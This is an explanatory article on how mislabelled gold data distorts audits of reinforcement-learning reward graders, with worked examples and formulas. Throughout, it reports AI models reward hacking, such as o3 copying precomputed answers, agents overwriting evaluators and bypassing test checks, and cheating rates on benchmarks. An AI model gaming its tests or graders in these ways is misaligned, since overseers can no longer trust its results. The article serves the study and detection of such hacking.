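# How small errors in gold labels distort the measured false-positive rate of a reward grader

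## Reward graders, gold labels and the two kinds of error

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several outputs for each task, a program called the reward grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a test suite that runs the model's code, a rule that compares the final answer with an answer key, or another language model that judges the output. Many training setups give a reward of 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one.

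A reward grader can reject good outputs, which deprives the model of some learning signal, or accept bad ones, which trains the model to produce more of them. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a common training algorithm that compares each output with others for the same prompt) amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including its mistakes. Developers therefore want to know the grader's false-positive rate, or how often it accepts a bad output. The usual way to estimate this rate is an audit, in which people or another model judge a sample of outputs and the auditor counts their disagreements with the grader.

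The gold labels, which are the audit's own judgements, also contain errors. If bad outputs make up only a small part of the sample, even a low rate of mislabelling good outputs can leave many good outputs among those labelled bad. When the grader correctly accepts these, the audit counts them as false positives, so the measured false-positive rate partly reflects the labellers' mistakes. The size of the distortion depends on how common bad outputs are, how common label errors are, and whether the label errors are correlated with the grader's verdicts.

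### The audit and its four cells

An audit starts with a sample of outputs that the grader has already accepted or rejected. A labeller (an expert, a panel, a stronger model or a more thorough test suite) marks each output "valid" or "invalid". This label is called "gold" because the audit treats it as the truth, even though it may be wrong. Each output then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and the grader's verdict.

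| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label "valid" | W: counted as true positives | X: counted as false negatives |
| Gold label "invalid" | Y: counted as false positives | Z: counted as true negatives |

The measured false-positive rate is Y / (Y + Z), the fraction of the bottom row that the grader accepted. If a labeller marks a good solution invalid and the grader accepts it, the solution is counted as a false positive in Y, even though the grader made no mistake. We need a few symbols to distinguish whether a solution is valid from how it was labelled.

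| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| h | hack share | fraction of audited outputs that are truly hacked, or truly invalid where honest failures count too |
| f | true false-positive rate | P(grader accepts, given truly invalid) |
| t | valid-acceptance rate | P(grader accepts, given truly valid) |
| a | false-invalid rate | P(label "invalid", given truly valid) |
| b | missed-hack rate | P(label "valid", given truly invalid) |
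| f* | measured false-positive rate | P(grader accepts, given label "invalid") |
| none | false share of acceptances | P(truly invalid, given grader accepts) |

Here f and t describe the grader, a and b describe the labels, and h describes the sample. With perfect labels, f* equals f. Otherwise, in the simplest case, f* is a weighted average of f and t, with weights that depend on h, a and b. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define the grader's side of this table in the same way, with one rate for accepting incorrect outputs (f) and one for rejecting correct ones (1 − t). They also require the two rates to sum to less than one, which means the grader must accept correct outputs more often than incorrect ones (f < t).

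The false share of acceptances, which is one minus the grader's precision, is easy to mistake for f. It equals hf / (hf + (1 − h)t), so it falls as hacks become rarer, even if the grader stays the same. A grader that accepts half of all hacks can still have a false share near zero if very few submissions are hacks.

### What belongs in the denominator

"Truly invalid" covers both reward hacks and honest failures. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) use "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, such as hard-coding the expected answers or overwriting the function that checks them. An honest failure is a real attempt that didn't work. A weak test suite can accept either, and an auditor has to decide whether both go into the bottom row.

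*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, shows how much a false-positive rate can depend on which invalid outputs are counted. The benchmark's developers sorted 526 failures from a subset of failed runs by cause. Only 81 (15.4%) were reward hacking, and most of the rest were broken code or timeouts. Suppose another grader checked the same 526 outputs and accepted eight of the hacks and nothing else. Its false-positive rate would be about 10% among hacks but 1.5% among all invalid outputs. Including many timeouts lowers the rate because they are easy to reject. Including other kinds of failure can raise it, since a nearly correct fix may pass tests that would catch a crude hack.

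In the same benchmark, 132 of 1,300 runs (10.2%) submitted a deliberate bypass of the checks, and none of those submissions earned a reward. The hack share h was therefore about a tenth, while the measured false-positive rate f for hacks was zero, at least for the hacks that left traces an auditor could find.

An output can also be both correct and hacked. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to extract identifiers from a 50 MB log, found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, and the answers were right. If a grader accepts this output, the acceptance is correct when the gold label depends only on the answer, but a false positive when the label depends on whether the model did the task. Thaman avoids this ambiguity by reporting correctness and exploitation as separate scores, which works only because the benchmark doesn't need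 to combine them into a single gold label.

Missing verdicts also change the rate. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Gemini reached its answer without doing the work in 25.8% of all runs and 36.2% of runs that received a verdict. Depending on how the missing verdicts would have gone, the true figure could be anywhere from 25.8% to 54.6%. The paper also reports that 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus and 10 of 21 for GPT-Sol were gamed, which measures the share of acceptances that are false. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the same kind of share when it gives hacking rates of 10% to 14% for models on LeetCode programming problems after reinforcement learning, because its denominator is the set of samples that passed the visible tests, and none of the figures from either paper is an estimate of f.

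### Which way "positive" points

For a reward grader, a positive is an output accepted as valid. Much of the writing on reward hacking uses the word the other way round, because it relies on hack detectors, for which a positive is an output flagged as a hack. Quan and colleagues report false-positive rates of 2.2% to 35.3% for six language models, where a false positive is a clean output that the model flagged as a hack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term the same way in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which says that its two ways of finding hacks had a "very high false-positive rate". For a grader, that error would be a wrongful rejection. If the detector's output serves as the gold label, its false-positive rate is a and its miss rate is b.

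Even within one orientation, the denominators can differ. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged as exploits, found 3 of them clean, and calls this a 6% false-positive rate, using flagged runs as the denominator. If the classifier flagged about 6.5% of all runs, which was the average exploit rate in the study, then false flags come to roughly 0.4% of all runs, and the false-invalid rate a is also about 0.4%. Using 6% for a would overstate it by a factor of about fifteen.

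Medical papers usually treat disease as the positive condition, so "prevalence" is the fraction of patients who have it. For a grader, the positive condition is validity, and its prevalence is 1 − h. Rare hacks therefore correspond to a *high* prevalence in a medical paper, and results about rare diseases apply to rare hacks only after the two classes are swapped. With validity as the positive condition, a grader's t is its sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity.

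### How common hacked outputs are

Gupta and Joshi cite Thaman's exploit rates of 0% to 22.3% for 13 frontier models acting as tool-using agents under script-based graders. That range combines two sets of tasks. On the standard versions, the rates ran from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). On harder versions, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, they ran from 1.2% to 22.3%. Stricter checks and reduced file access cut the average from 6.5% to 0.8%. These rates count what models did, according to the logs, and don't directly measure how often a grader accepted an exploit as a correct solution.

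Other measurements on tasks without deliberate bait are similar, with some extreme exceptions. METR found o3 hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, its suite of autonomous software tasks, but more than 43 times as often (around 30%) on RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. In *SWE-Marathon*, among the models with the most runs, the share of submitted bypasses ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

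Hacks are common where researchers plant an opportunity to cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which puts optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks, reports rates from 20.8% to 76.1%, depending on the model. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report overall scores from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The overall score isn't quite an h, because unsuccessful attempts can count as cheating and the score averages ten categories, one of which measures sycophancy rather than a fraction of runs. Neither benchmark estimates the hack share of an ordinary training run, because both are designed to provoke cheating.

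However, an ordinary training run can also produce a very high hack rate on its own. In one run tabulated by Gupta and Joshi, the model could overwrite its evaluator, and the hack rate reached 99.9%. The rate also depends on the software around the model. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from its provider's agent software to a general-purpose one, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats such rates as specific to the task and the scaffold. It asks that any report of a rate state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the model's opportunity to inspect the tests, and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. An h of 1% or 5% is realistic for many audits, but the auditor has to establish it for the sample being audited.

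### How often gold labels are wrong

The best-documented recent case involving tests is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models make real changes to software repositories and hidden tests determine whether they succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

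A test suite is a grader when it determines the reward, but it becomes the gold label when someone uses it to score another grader, such as a language-model judge. Overly strict tests then produce false-invalid errors, because they fail working code over details the prompt didn't specify. Tests with low coverage produce missed-hack errors, because they pass incomplete fixes. The 30% is a share of tasks, not a value for a or b, because a broken task may still label most outputs correctly.

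Older figures also mix units in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, an early set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. They also cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. If those checkers had supplied the gold labels, more than a third of the responses labelled invalid would have been valid. Another audit, which examined the tests for the MBPP programming problems, found that only about half of the apparent false positives were wrong.

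Missed hacks are harder to count. Thaman also inspected 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits, which is reassuring but weak evidence. If 3% of unflagged runs had been exploits, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in five, and at the study's average exploit rate the classifier would be missing nearly a third of all exploits. Published false-invalid rates range from the roughly 0.4% implied by Thaman's check to 35.3% for the weakest detector in *RH-Detect*, so an assumption of 2% or 3% is not harsh.

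### Label errors that ignore the verdict and label errors that follow it

Two audits with the same a and b can still go wrong in different ways. An annotator who labels the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts may occasionally click the wrong button, on accepted and rejected outputs alike. These label errors are nondifferential, which means that, given the truth about an output, the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the grader's verdict. The annotator may still be worse at spotting hacks than at recognising good work, so a and b need not be equal.

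If an annotator can see the grader's verdict and defers to it on difficult cases, a hacked output that the grader accepted is more likely to be labeled "valid" than an equally hacked output that the grader rejected. These label errors are called differential because they depend on the grader's verdict.

Hiding the grader's verdicts from the annotator does not always prevent label errors that follow those verdicts. Cai and colleagues assume in their basic model that a grader's error rates are the same for every output of a given correctness, but concede that in practice a spurious phrase can make a false positive more likely. If the phrase also sways the annotator, the annotator and the grader will wrongly accept some of the same outputs.

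## An audit of 10,000 outputs with random label errors

The arithmetic is simplest when label errors don't depend on the grader's verdict. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 outputs are hacked (h = 1%) and, for now, that the rest are valid. The grader accepts 5% of the hacked outputs (f = 5%) and 95% of the valid ones (t = 95%), and the labeller mislabels 2% of each kind (a = b = 2%).

These numbers are invented, but the hack share is close to that in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks. Language models read all 2,912 trials by fourteen AI models, and people checked each finding by hand. They confirmed exploit attempts in 38 trials (1.3%). A labeller who wrongly flagged 2% of the other 2,874 trials would have added about 57 false findings to the 38 real ones.

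### The audit, cell by cell

The sample contains 100 hacked outputs, of which the labeller marks 98 invalid and 2 valid. Of the 9,900 valid outputs, the labeller marks 9,702 valid and 198 invalid. The grader accepts 5% of the hacked outputs and 95% of the valid ones, regardless of their labels. The counts below are averages over many audits, so some are fractions.

| Truth and label | Outputs | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
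|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked, labelled invalid | 98 | 4.9 | 93.1 |
| Hacked, labelled valid | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Valid, labelled invalid | 198 | 188.1 | 9.9 |
| Valid, labelled valid | 9,702 | 9,216.9 | 485.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,410 | 590 |

The auditor can see only the labels. Of the 296 outputs labelled invalid, the grader accepted 193, so the measured false-positive rate f* is 193/296, or 65%, compared with a true rate of 5%.

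About 188 of those 193 apparent false positives are valid outputs that the grader was right to accept, and only about five are hacks. The labeller therefore made 97% of the errors that the auditor attributes to the grader.

Little else in the audit looks wrong. The measured valid-acceptance rate is 94.98%, almost exactly the true 95%, because only two of the 9,704 outputs labelled valid are hacks. The grader agrees with the labels on 93.2% of the sample, compared with its true accuracy of 95%. An auditor who looked only at overall agreement would have no reason to worry. The share of outputs labelled invalid is 2.96%, about three times the true hack share, but an auditor with no other estimate of h would not notice the discrepancy.

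The measured share of accepted outputs that are bad is also too high. The auditor counts 193 bad outputs among the 9,410 accepted (2.05%), but only 5 (0.05%) are actually bad. If s is the true share, the measured share is s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a. With a = 2%, the measured share can't fall below 2%, however good the grader is.

Label errors distort the measured rate much less when false acceptances are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 324 of 5,016 trajectories (6.5%) in a software-repair training set had rewarded patches that were wrong fixes. For 290 of the 324, the auditors also produced a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails. If the other 34 were all labelling mistakes, the share would still be 5.8%.

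A larger audit would not correct the measured false-positive rate, f*, of 65%. With 296 outputs labelled invalid, the standard error of f* is about 2.8 percentage points. An audit ten times as large would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points, but the estimate would still centre on 65%.

### The formula for f*

An output can receive the label "invalid" in two ways. It can be hacked and correctly labelled, which happens to a fraction h(1 − b) of the sample, or it can be valid and mislabelled, which happens to a fraction (1 − h)a. The share of "invalid" labels that are right is therefore

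w = h(1 − b) / [h(1 − b) + (1 − h)a]

The grader accepts the correctly labelled hacks at rate f. It accepts the mislabelled valid outputs at rate t, the same as any other valid output, because the label errors are nondifferential. Weighting the two rates by their shares gives

f* = w·f + (1 − w)·t

In the example w is 98/296, or 33.1%, and f* is 0.331 × 5% + 0.669 × 95%, which comes to 65.2%. Subtracting f from both sides gives the bias:

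f* − f = (1 − w)(t − f)

The first factor is the share of "invalid" labels that are wrong, and it is never negative. The second is positive for any grader that accepts valid outputs more readily than hacked ones. The bias is therefore upward for every useful grader as long as the label errors are random in this sense. (Errors that depend on the verdict can push f* either way.)

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives the same expression for a medical test compared with an imperfect reference test. An invalid output corresponds to a diseased patient, so f* corresponds to one minus the measured sensitivity. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) works through a case with 10% prevalence, 10% label errors and a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each class. The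 measured sensitivity is 50%. The formula above gives the same answer, because w is one half and f* is therefore halfway between 20% and 80%, which is 50%.

The two kinds of label error don't do equal harm. If a = 0, then w = 1 and f* equals f, whatever b is. Suppose the labeller never marks a valid output invalid but misses half of all hacks. The auditor then has 50 outputs labelled invalid instead of 100, and the grader has accepted 2.5 of them, which is still 5%. The missed hacks cost the auditor sample size without biasing the rate. (They do lower the measured false share of acceptances, by half in this case, since half of the accepted hacks now pass as valid.)

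When a is above zero, b raises f* slightly further by removing correctly labelled hacks from the pool. With a at 2%, f* is 64.8% for a labeller who misses no hacks, 65.2% for one who misses 2%, and 69.1% for one who misses 20%. An auditor estimating f should therefore worry mainly about good outputs that the labeller calls bad, rather than missed hacks.

### The effect of the hack share

Changing only h in the main example gives the following results for 10,000 outputs.

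| Hack share h | Labelled invalid | Labelled invalid but truly valid | Labelled invalid and accepted | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 340 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 1,160 | 180 | 220 | 19% |
| 5% | 680 | 190 | 205 | 30% |
| 1% | 296 | 198 | 193 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 210 | 200 | 190 | 91% |

The grader and the labeller are the same in every row. From the first row to the last, real hacks fall from 5,000 to 10, while valid outputs labelled invalid only double. The measured rate therefore moves from near f to near t.

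At the lowest hack shares, some of the grader's apparent successes are cases where the grader and the labeller made the same mistake. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, studied a similar effect with patients whose brain recordings were mostly abnormal. As normal patients become rarer, a larger share of the patients classified as normal by both the test and the reference are actually abnormal. Similarly, in the bottom row of the table, the grader rejected about 19 of the 210 outputs labelled invalid, but just over half of those 19 are valid outputs that the grader and labeller both got wrong.

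The hack share can differ this much between repeated runs of a single experiment. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on LeetCode problems where it could redefine the function that runs the tests, and a stronger verifier rechecked the outputs that passed. In one version of the set-up, the share of "strict hacks" late in training ranged from 1.37% to 21.09% across three random seeds. With the grader and labeller from the main example, f* would be 59% in the run with the fewest hacks and 11% in the run with the most.

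Another version, which changed the reward for outputs that failed the stronger check, eliminated strict hacking in all three seeds. If an audit of such a run counted only hacks as invalid, every "invalid" label would be a mistake and f* would equal t, or 95%. During training, f* could therefore rise towards 95% because the model had stopped hacking.

### When label errors outnumber real false positives

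Most of the apparent false positives are label errors when

(1 − h)·t·a > h·f·(1 − b)

The left side is the fraction of the sample that is valid, mislabelled and accepted, and the right side is the fraction that is hacked, correctly labelled and accepted. In the main example they are 188.1 and 4.9 per 10,000. With the other rates fixed, the condition holds for any hack share below 28%. Even if a quarter of the outputs were hacked, the apparent false positives would include more labelling mistakes than hacks.

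Because the condition also contains f, it can hold even when many outputs are invalid, provided the grader accepts very few of them. Suppose h now counts honest failures as well as hacks, 40% of outputs are invalid, and a strict grader accepts only 0.5% of them, with t, a and b as before. Of the 4,000 invalid outputs, the labeller marks 3,920 invalid, and the grader accepts about 20 of these. Of the 6,000 valid outputs, the labeller marks 120 invalid, and the grader accepts 114 of these. The measured rate is 134/4,040, or 3.3%, more than six times the true rate of 0.5%, although 97% of the "invalid" labels are right.

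A developer who believed the 3.3% rate would think that more than 130 of the 4,000 bad outputs were earning reward, when the real number is 20.

Failure rates well above 40% are normal on hard tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, no combination of model and agent software passed more than 30% of its runs, so at least 70% of outputs were presumably invalid. At h = 70%, the same strict grader's measured false-positive rate would be 1.3%, and label errors would still account for most of the apparent false positives (57 per 10,000 outputs, compared with 34 real ones). A high failure rate reduces the bias but doesn't guarantee that an auditor can measure a very low f.

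### How accurate the labels would have to be

Suppose an auditor accepts a bias of one percentage point in the main example, so that a true 5% could be measured as 6%. Since t − f is 90 points, at most one "invalid" label in 90 can be wrong, or one mislabelled valid output for every 89 correctly labelled hacks. The audit has 98 correctly labelled hacks, so the limit is about 1.1 mistakes among the 9,900 valid outputs. The false-invalid rate a can therefore be at most about 0.011%. Two mistakes would raise f* to 6.8%.

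The limit on a loosens as hacks become more common. It is 0.12% at h = 10% and 1.1% at h = 50%, and a careful labeller might meet the second. At h = 1%, no published labeller comes close to the limit. The lowest false-invalid rate mentioned so far, the roughly 0.4% implied by Thaman's check of flagged runs, would still give an f* of 31%.

It would also be hard to show that a labeller had met the target. An auditor can estimate a by mixing known-good items into the sample, which are outputs that other evidence has already shown to be valid. To conclude with 95% confidence that a is below 0.011%, the auditor would need the labeller to judge about 27,000 known-good items without a mistake.

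A cheaper option is to combine labels. Subtil and colleagues analyse two ways of combining two imperfect tests into a composite reference: count a case as positive only if both tests are positive, or if either is. Suppose two labellers each have a = b = 2% and err independently. If the auditor requires both to say "invalid", the combined false-invalid rate is 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, and f* falls to 8.6%. The missed-hack rate rises to about 4%, but this has little effect on the estimate. If one vote is enough, the false-invalid rate nearly doubles and f* rises to 77%. The second rule is therefore much worse for estimating f, though auditors who worry about missing hacks may find it more natural.

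The two-vote rule depends on the labellers making independent errors. A valid solution that looks like a hack, for example because it hard-codes a legitimate constant, may fool both of them. If the second labeller repeated a quarter of the first one's false-invalid errors, the rule would give an f* of more than a third. Requiring three fully independent labellers to agree would bring the bias below a tenth of a point, but finding three people or models whose mistakes don't overlap is harder than hiring three labellers.

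### Graders in the wrong order

Label errors not only make the 65% figure too high in absolute terms, but can also reverse the order of graders when a developer uses f* to choose between them. The same labels distort every grader's score, but the distortion is larger for some graders than for others.

A second grader with f = 10% and t = 80% accepts twice as many hacks as the first and rejects four times as many valid outputs, so it is worse in both respects. On the same 296 outputs labelled invalid, it accepts 9.8 hacks and 158.4 valid outputs, which gives an f* of 57%. The first grader's f* was 65%, so a developer who chose the grader with the lower f* would choose the worse one.

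Rejecting valid outputs lowers the second grader's f*. Two thirds of the outputs labelled invalid are actually valid, and when the grader wrongly rejects one of these, the audit counts it as a caught hack. In this audit, a one-point change in t therefore moves f* about twice as far as a one-point change in f. The ranking of the two graders by f* reverses when the hack share drops below 5.8%.

f* can mislead in the same way when a developer improves a single grader. If the developer halves the first grader's true false-positive rate, from 5% to 2.5%, f* falls from 65.2% to 64.4%, a change well within sampling error. If the developer instead makes the grader accept more valid outputs, raising t from 95% to 99%, f* rises to 68%. A perfect grader, which accepts every valid output and no hacks, would have an f* of 67%, while a grader that decided by coin toss would have an f* of 50%.

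Random label errors shrink the difference between a grader's two acceptance rates, t − f, but preserve the ranking of graders by that difference. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for balanced error, the average of a classifier's two error rates, which falls as t − f rises. If v is the share of "valid" labels that are right, the measured difference is (v + w − 1)(t − f). The multiplier depends only on the sample and its labels, so it is the same for every grader. In the main example it is 0.331, so the first grader's true difference of 0.90 becomes 0.30 and the second's 0.70 becomes 0.23. The paper also shows that balanced error, up to scaling, is the only linear combination of the two error rates that keeps a straight-line relation to its true value under every choice of noise.

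Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the same quantity for choosing language-model judges. Statisticians call t − f Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of it. One reason they give is that J, unlike precision or F1, does not depend on how common each class is. But they assume that the gold labels are correct, and Foody shows in simulations that J does depend on how common each class is when those labels contain errors.

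The ranking is therefore reliable only among graders scored on the same labelled sample. If one team audits the first grader where h is 1% and another audits the second where h is 10%, the measured differences are 0.30 and 0.59, and the worse grader again ranks first. Even on a shared sample, the label errors shrink the gap between the two graders from 0.20 to 0.07, so random variation can hide it more easily.

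The difference t − f may also not be what the developer wants to know, because it gives equal weight to accepting good outputs and rejecting hacks. A developer who worries far more about accepting hacks than about rejecting good outputs might reasonably prefer a grader with f = 1% and t = 80% to the first grader, although its difference is smaller. The developer can't make that choice from the measured difference alone, because it doesn't give f separately. To estimate f, the auditor needs fewer label errors, a correction that uses a known error rate, or a sample with more hacks.

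### Enriching the audit with suspected hacks

The bias is much smaller at h = 50% than at h = 1%, so an auditor can try to build a sample with a higher share of hacks. If the auditor could take all 100 hacks from the main example and add 100 randomly chosen valid outputs, f* would fall from 65% to 6.8%, and the labeller would read 200 outputs instead of 10,000. The new estimate would be much more useful, even though its standard error would be about 2.5 points because the sample would still contain only 100 hacks.

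*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces TRACE, a dataset of about this composition. Of its 517 agent trajectories, 249 are benign and the other 52% contain hacks. Auditing the grader in the main example on TRACE, with the same labelling errors, would give an f* of 6.7%.

Collot and colleagues also describe a balanced set as ideal for measuring a judge, but hard to get because nobody knows the true labels while assembling it. Discarding examples of the common class after labelling wastes expensive labels, and adding examples of the rare class changes what the sample represents.

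In practice, an auditor uses a detector to find likely hacks. Suppose the detector flags 80 of the 100 hacks and 1% of the valid outputs. The flagged set then contains 80 hacks and 99 valid outputs, so 45% of it is hacks. If the 80 flagged hacks are typical of all 100 and the labeller's error rates stay at 2%, f* is 7.2%.

Both of those assumptions can fail. The 20 hacks that the detector missed are probably subtler than the 80 it found, and a grader is more likely to accept subtle hacks. Suppose the grader accepted 2 of the 80 flagged hacks and 3 of the 20 missed ones. Its overall f is still 5%, but it is 2.5% among the flagged hacks and 15% among the missed ones. The auditor would measure 4.8% on the flagged set, which is close to the true rate only because the label errors happen to offset the unrepresentative sample. With perfect labels, the auditor would measure 2.5%, half the true rate.

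The flagged valid outputs aren't typical either. The detector flagged them because they resemble hacks, and that resemblance may also mislead the labeller. If the false-invalid rate were 20% among these 99 outputs instead of 2%, and the flagged hacks were typical, f* would be 23%.

If the auditor also samples the unflagged outputs at random and weights the two groups by their true sizes, the estimate for the whole population returns to 65%. This is because the unflagged group has 20 hacks among 9,821 outputs, and a labeller with a 2% error rate would mark about 196 of its valid outputs invalid. Enrichment reduces the bias only to the extent that the auditor leaves out the unflagged outputs and assumes that the hacks among them are like the ones the detector found.

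METR's experience with o3 and earlier models provides some evidence on how safe that assumption is. METR used two filters to select suspicious runs for manual review. One looked for abnormally high scores, and the other was a language model that read the transcripts. To check the filters, METR compared them on a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. Of the five hacks they caught, two were caught by both filters, two by only the language model, and one by only the score filter. Neither filter caught all five, though five hacks are too few to estimate a miss rate.

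The score filter also biases estimates of f, because it selects hacks that worked. On the RE-Bench tasks, METR began with the high-scoring runs, then read every run in the three task families where it had found cheating. The second step found many more hacks, since many attempts had failed. An auditor who stopped after the first step would have a sample of almost only hacks that the scorer had rewarded, and would measure a false-positive rate near 100% even with perfect labels.

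Generated hacks avoid the need for a detector, but they may not resemble what a model does in training. For TRACE, three software engineers reviewed the generated trajectories for realism and for the presence and type of hack, and accepted about 81% of them. This is evidence that the accepted trajectories look plausible to engineers, but it doesn't show whether a particular grader accepts generated hacks as often as natural ones. To find that out, an auditor would need to collect some natural hacks and compare the grader's acceptance rates on the two kinds.

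## The same audit when label errors follow the grader's verdict

If the labeller's mistakes depend on the grader's verdict, the measured false-positive rate f* can fall below the true rate, making the grader look safer than it is. This example uses the same 10,000 outputs and the same grader as before (h = 1%, f = 5%, t = 95%), but changes which outputs the labeller mislabels. The grader still accepts 5 of the 100 hacks and 9,405 of the 9,900 valid outputs.

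### The formula with four error rates

Each of the two label-error rates now splits in two. Let a_acc be the false-invalid rate on valid outputs that the grader accepted and a_rej the rate on those it rejected. Let b_acc and b_rej be the missed-hack rates on accepted and rejected hacks. As a share of the whole sample, the outputs that are accepted and labelled invalid are

Y = h·f·(1 − b_acc) + (1 − h)·t·a_acc

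and those that are rejected and labelled invalid are

Z = h·(1 − f)·(1 − b_rej) + (1 − h)·(1 − t)·a_rej

The measured rate is still f* = Y / (Y + Z). If the labeller errs equally often on accepted and rejected outputs, this reduces to the weighted average of f and t from the random case.

Subtil and colleagues write the equivalent result for medical tests as the random-error formula plus a covariance term. For graders, this term lowers f* when the grader and the labeller share mistakes more often than chance would produce, and raises it when they tend to make different ones. Random errors raise f*, so shared mistakes reduce that bias and can reverse it.

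The table compares the random case with three other ways of placing the errors. The four middle columns count outputs labelled invalid.

| Label errors | Hacks, accepted | Valid, accepted | Hacks, rejected | Valid, rejected | f* | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, a = b = 2% | 4.9 | 188.1 | 93.1 | 9.9 | 65% | 98.0% |
| All false "invalid" labels on rejected outputs | 4.9 | 0 | 93.1 | 198 | 1.7% | 98.0% |
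| Misses mostly on accepted hacks, a = 0 | 1 | 0 | 93.1 | 0 | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| The same misses, with random a = 2% | 1 | 188.1 | 93.1 | 9.9 | 65% | 98.0% |

### False "invalid" labels on rejected outputs

Suppose the labeller makes as many mistakes of each kind as in the random case, but all 198 false "invalid" labels are on valid outputs that the grader rejected. This could happen if the labeller sees each verdict, checks accepted solutions leniently and searches rejected ones for faults. The grader rejected 495 valid outputs, so a_rej is 40%, while a_acc is zero. Of the 296 outputs labelled invalid, the grader accepted 4.9, so f* is 1.7%, a third of the true rate.

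The other figures in this audit also make the grader look better than it is. The measured valid-acceptance rate is 96.9%, while the true rate is 95%. The grader agrees with the labels on 97.0% of the sample, which is two points above its true accuracy, whereas with random label errors the agreement was about two points below it.

To find how lopsided the labels must be before f* drops below f, compare accepted with rejected outputs inside the "invalid" pile. If the labeller misses accepted and rejected hacks equally often, the correctly labelled hacks are accepted and rejected in the ratio f to 1 − f. For the mislabelled valid outputs the ratio is t·a_acc to (1 − t)·a_rej. Adding them to the pile pulls f* below f only when their ratio is the lower of the two, which means

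a_rej / a_acc > t(1 − f) / [(1 − t)f]

The right-hand side is the grader's odds ratio, which is the odds that it accepts a valid output divided by the odds that it accepts a hack. Here the odds are 19 to 1 and 1 to 19, so the ratio is 361. To meet the condition, a labeller would have to mislabel rejected valid outputs more than 361 times as often as accepted ones. The hack share doesn't appear in the condition, so rarer hacks make f* more extreme without changing its direction.

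With the number of false "invalid" labels held at 198, f* falls as follows.

| a_rej / a_acc | False "invalid" labels on accepted outputs | f* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 65% |
| 10 | 130 | 45% |
| 100 | 32 | 12% |
| 361 | 10 | 5% |
| no errors on accepted outputs | 0 | 1.7% |

A labeller who is ten times harsher on rejected outputs therefore still makes the grader's measured false-positive rate nine times too high. The grader accepted 19 valid outputs for every valid one it rejected, so even a very low labelling error rate on accepted outputs produces many apparent false positives. If a_acc is above 0.28%, reversal by this route is impossible, because a_rej would have to exceed 100%.

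The threshold is lower for worse graders. It is 36 for the grader with f = 10% and t = 80%, and 1 for a grader that decides by coin toss. Even if all 198 false "invalid" labels fell on accepted outputs, f* would rise only from 65% to 69%.

### Missed hacks that the grader also accepted

Missed hacks have no such threshold to clear. If a is zero, only real hacks are labelled invalid, and the odds form of the formula is short:

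f* / (1 − f*) = [f / (1 − f)] × [(1 − b_acc) / (1 − b_rej)]

Any excess of misses on accepted hacks makes the last factor less than one and lowers f*. Neither h nor t matters.

A labeller might never mark a valid output invalid, but miss 80% of the hacks that the grader accepted and 2% of those it rejected. This labeller catches the crude hacks but misses most of the subtle ones, which the grader also missed. Only one of the five accepted hacks is still labelled invalid, along with 93.1 of the 95 rejected ones. The measured rate f* is therefore 1.1%, although only about six labels in 10,000 are wrong. If the misses had been random, f* would have stayed at 5%.

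If the same labeller also has a random 2% false-invalid rate, 188.1 accepted valid outputs are again labelled invalid, and f* is 64.7%, compared with 65.2% when the labeller missed hacks at random. If the labeller missed all five accepted hacks, f* would be 64.6%. These differences are well within the audit's sampling error, so the auditor can't tell from f* whether the labeller caught every accepted hack or none.

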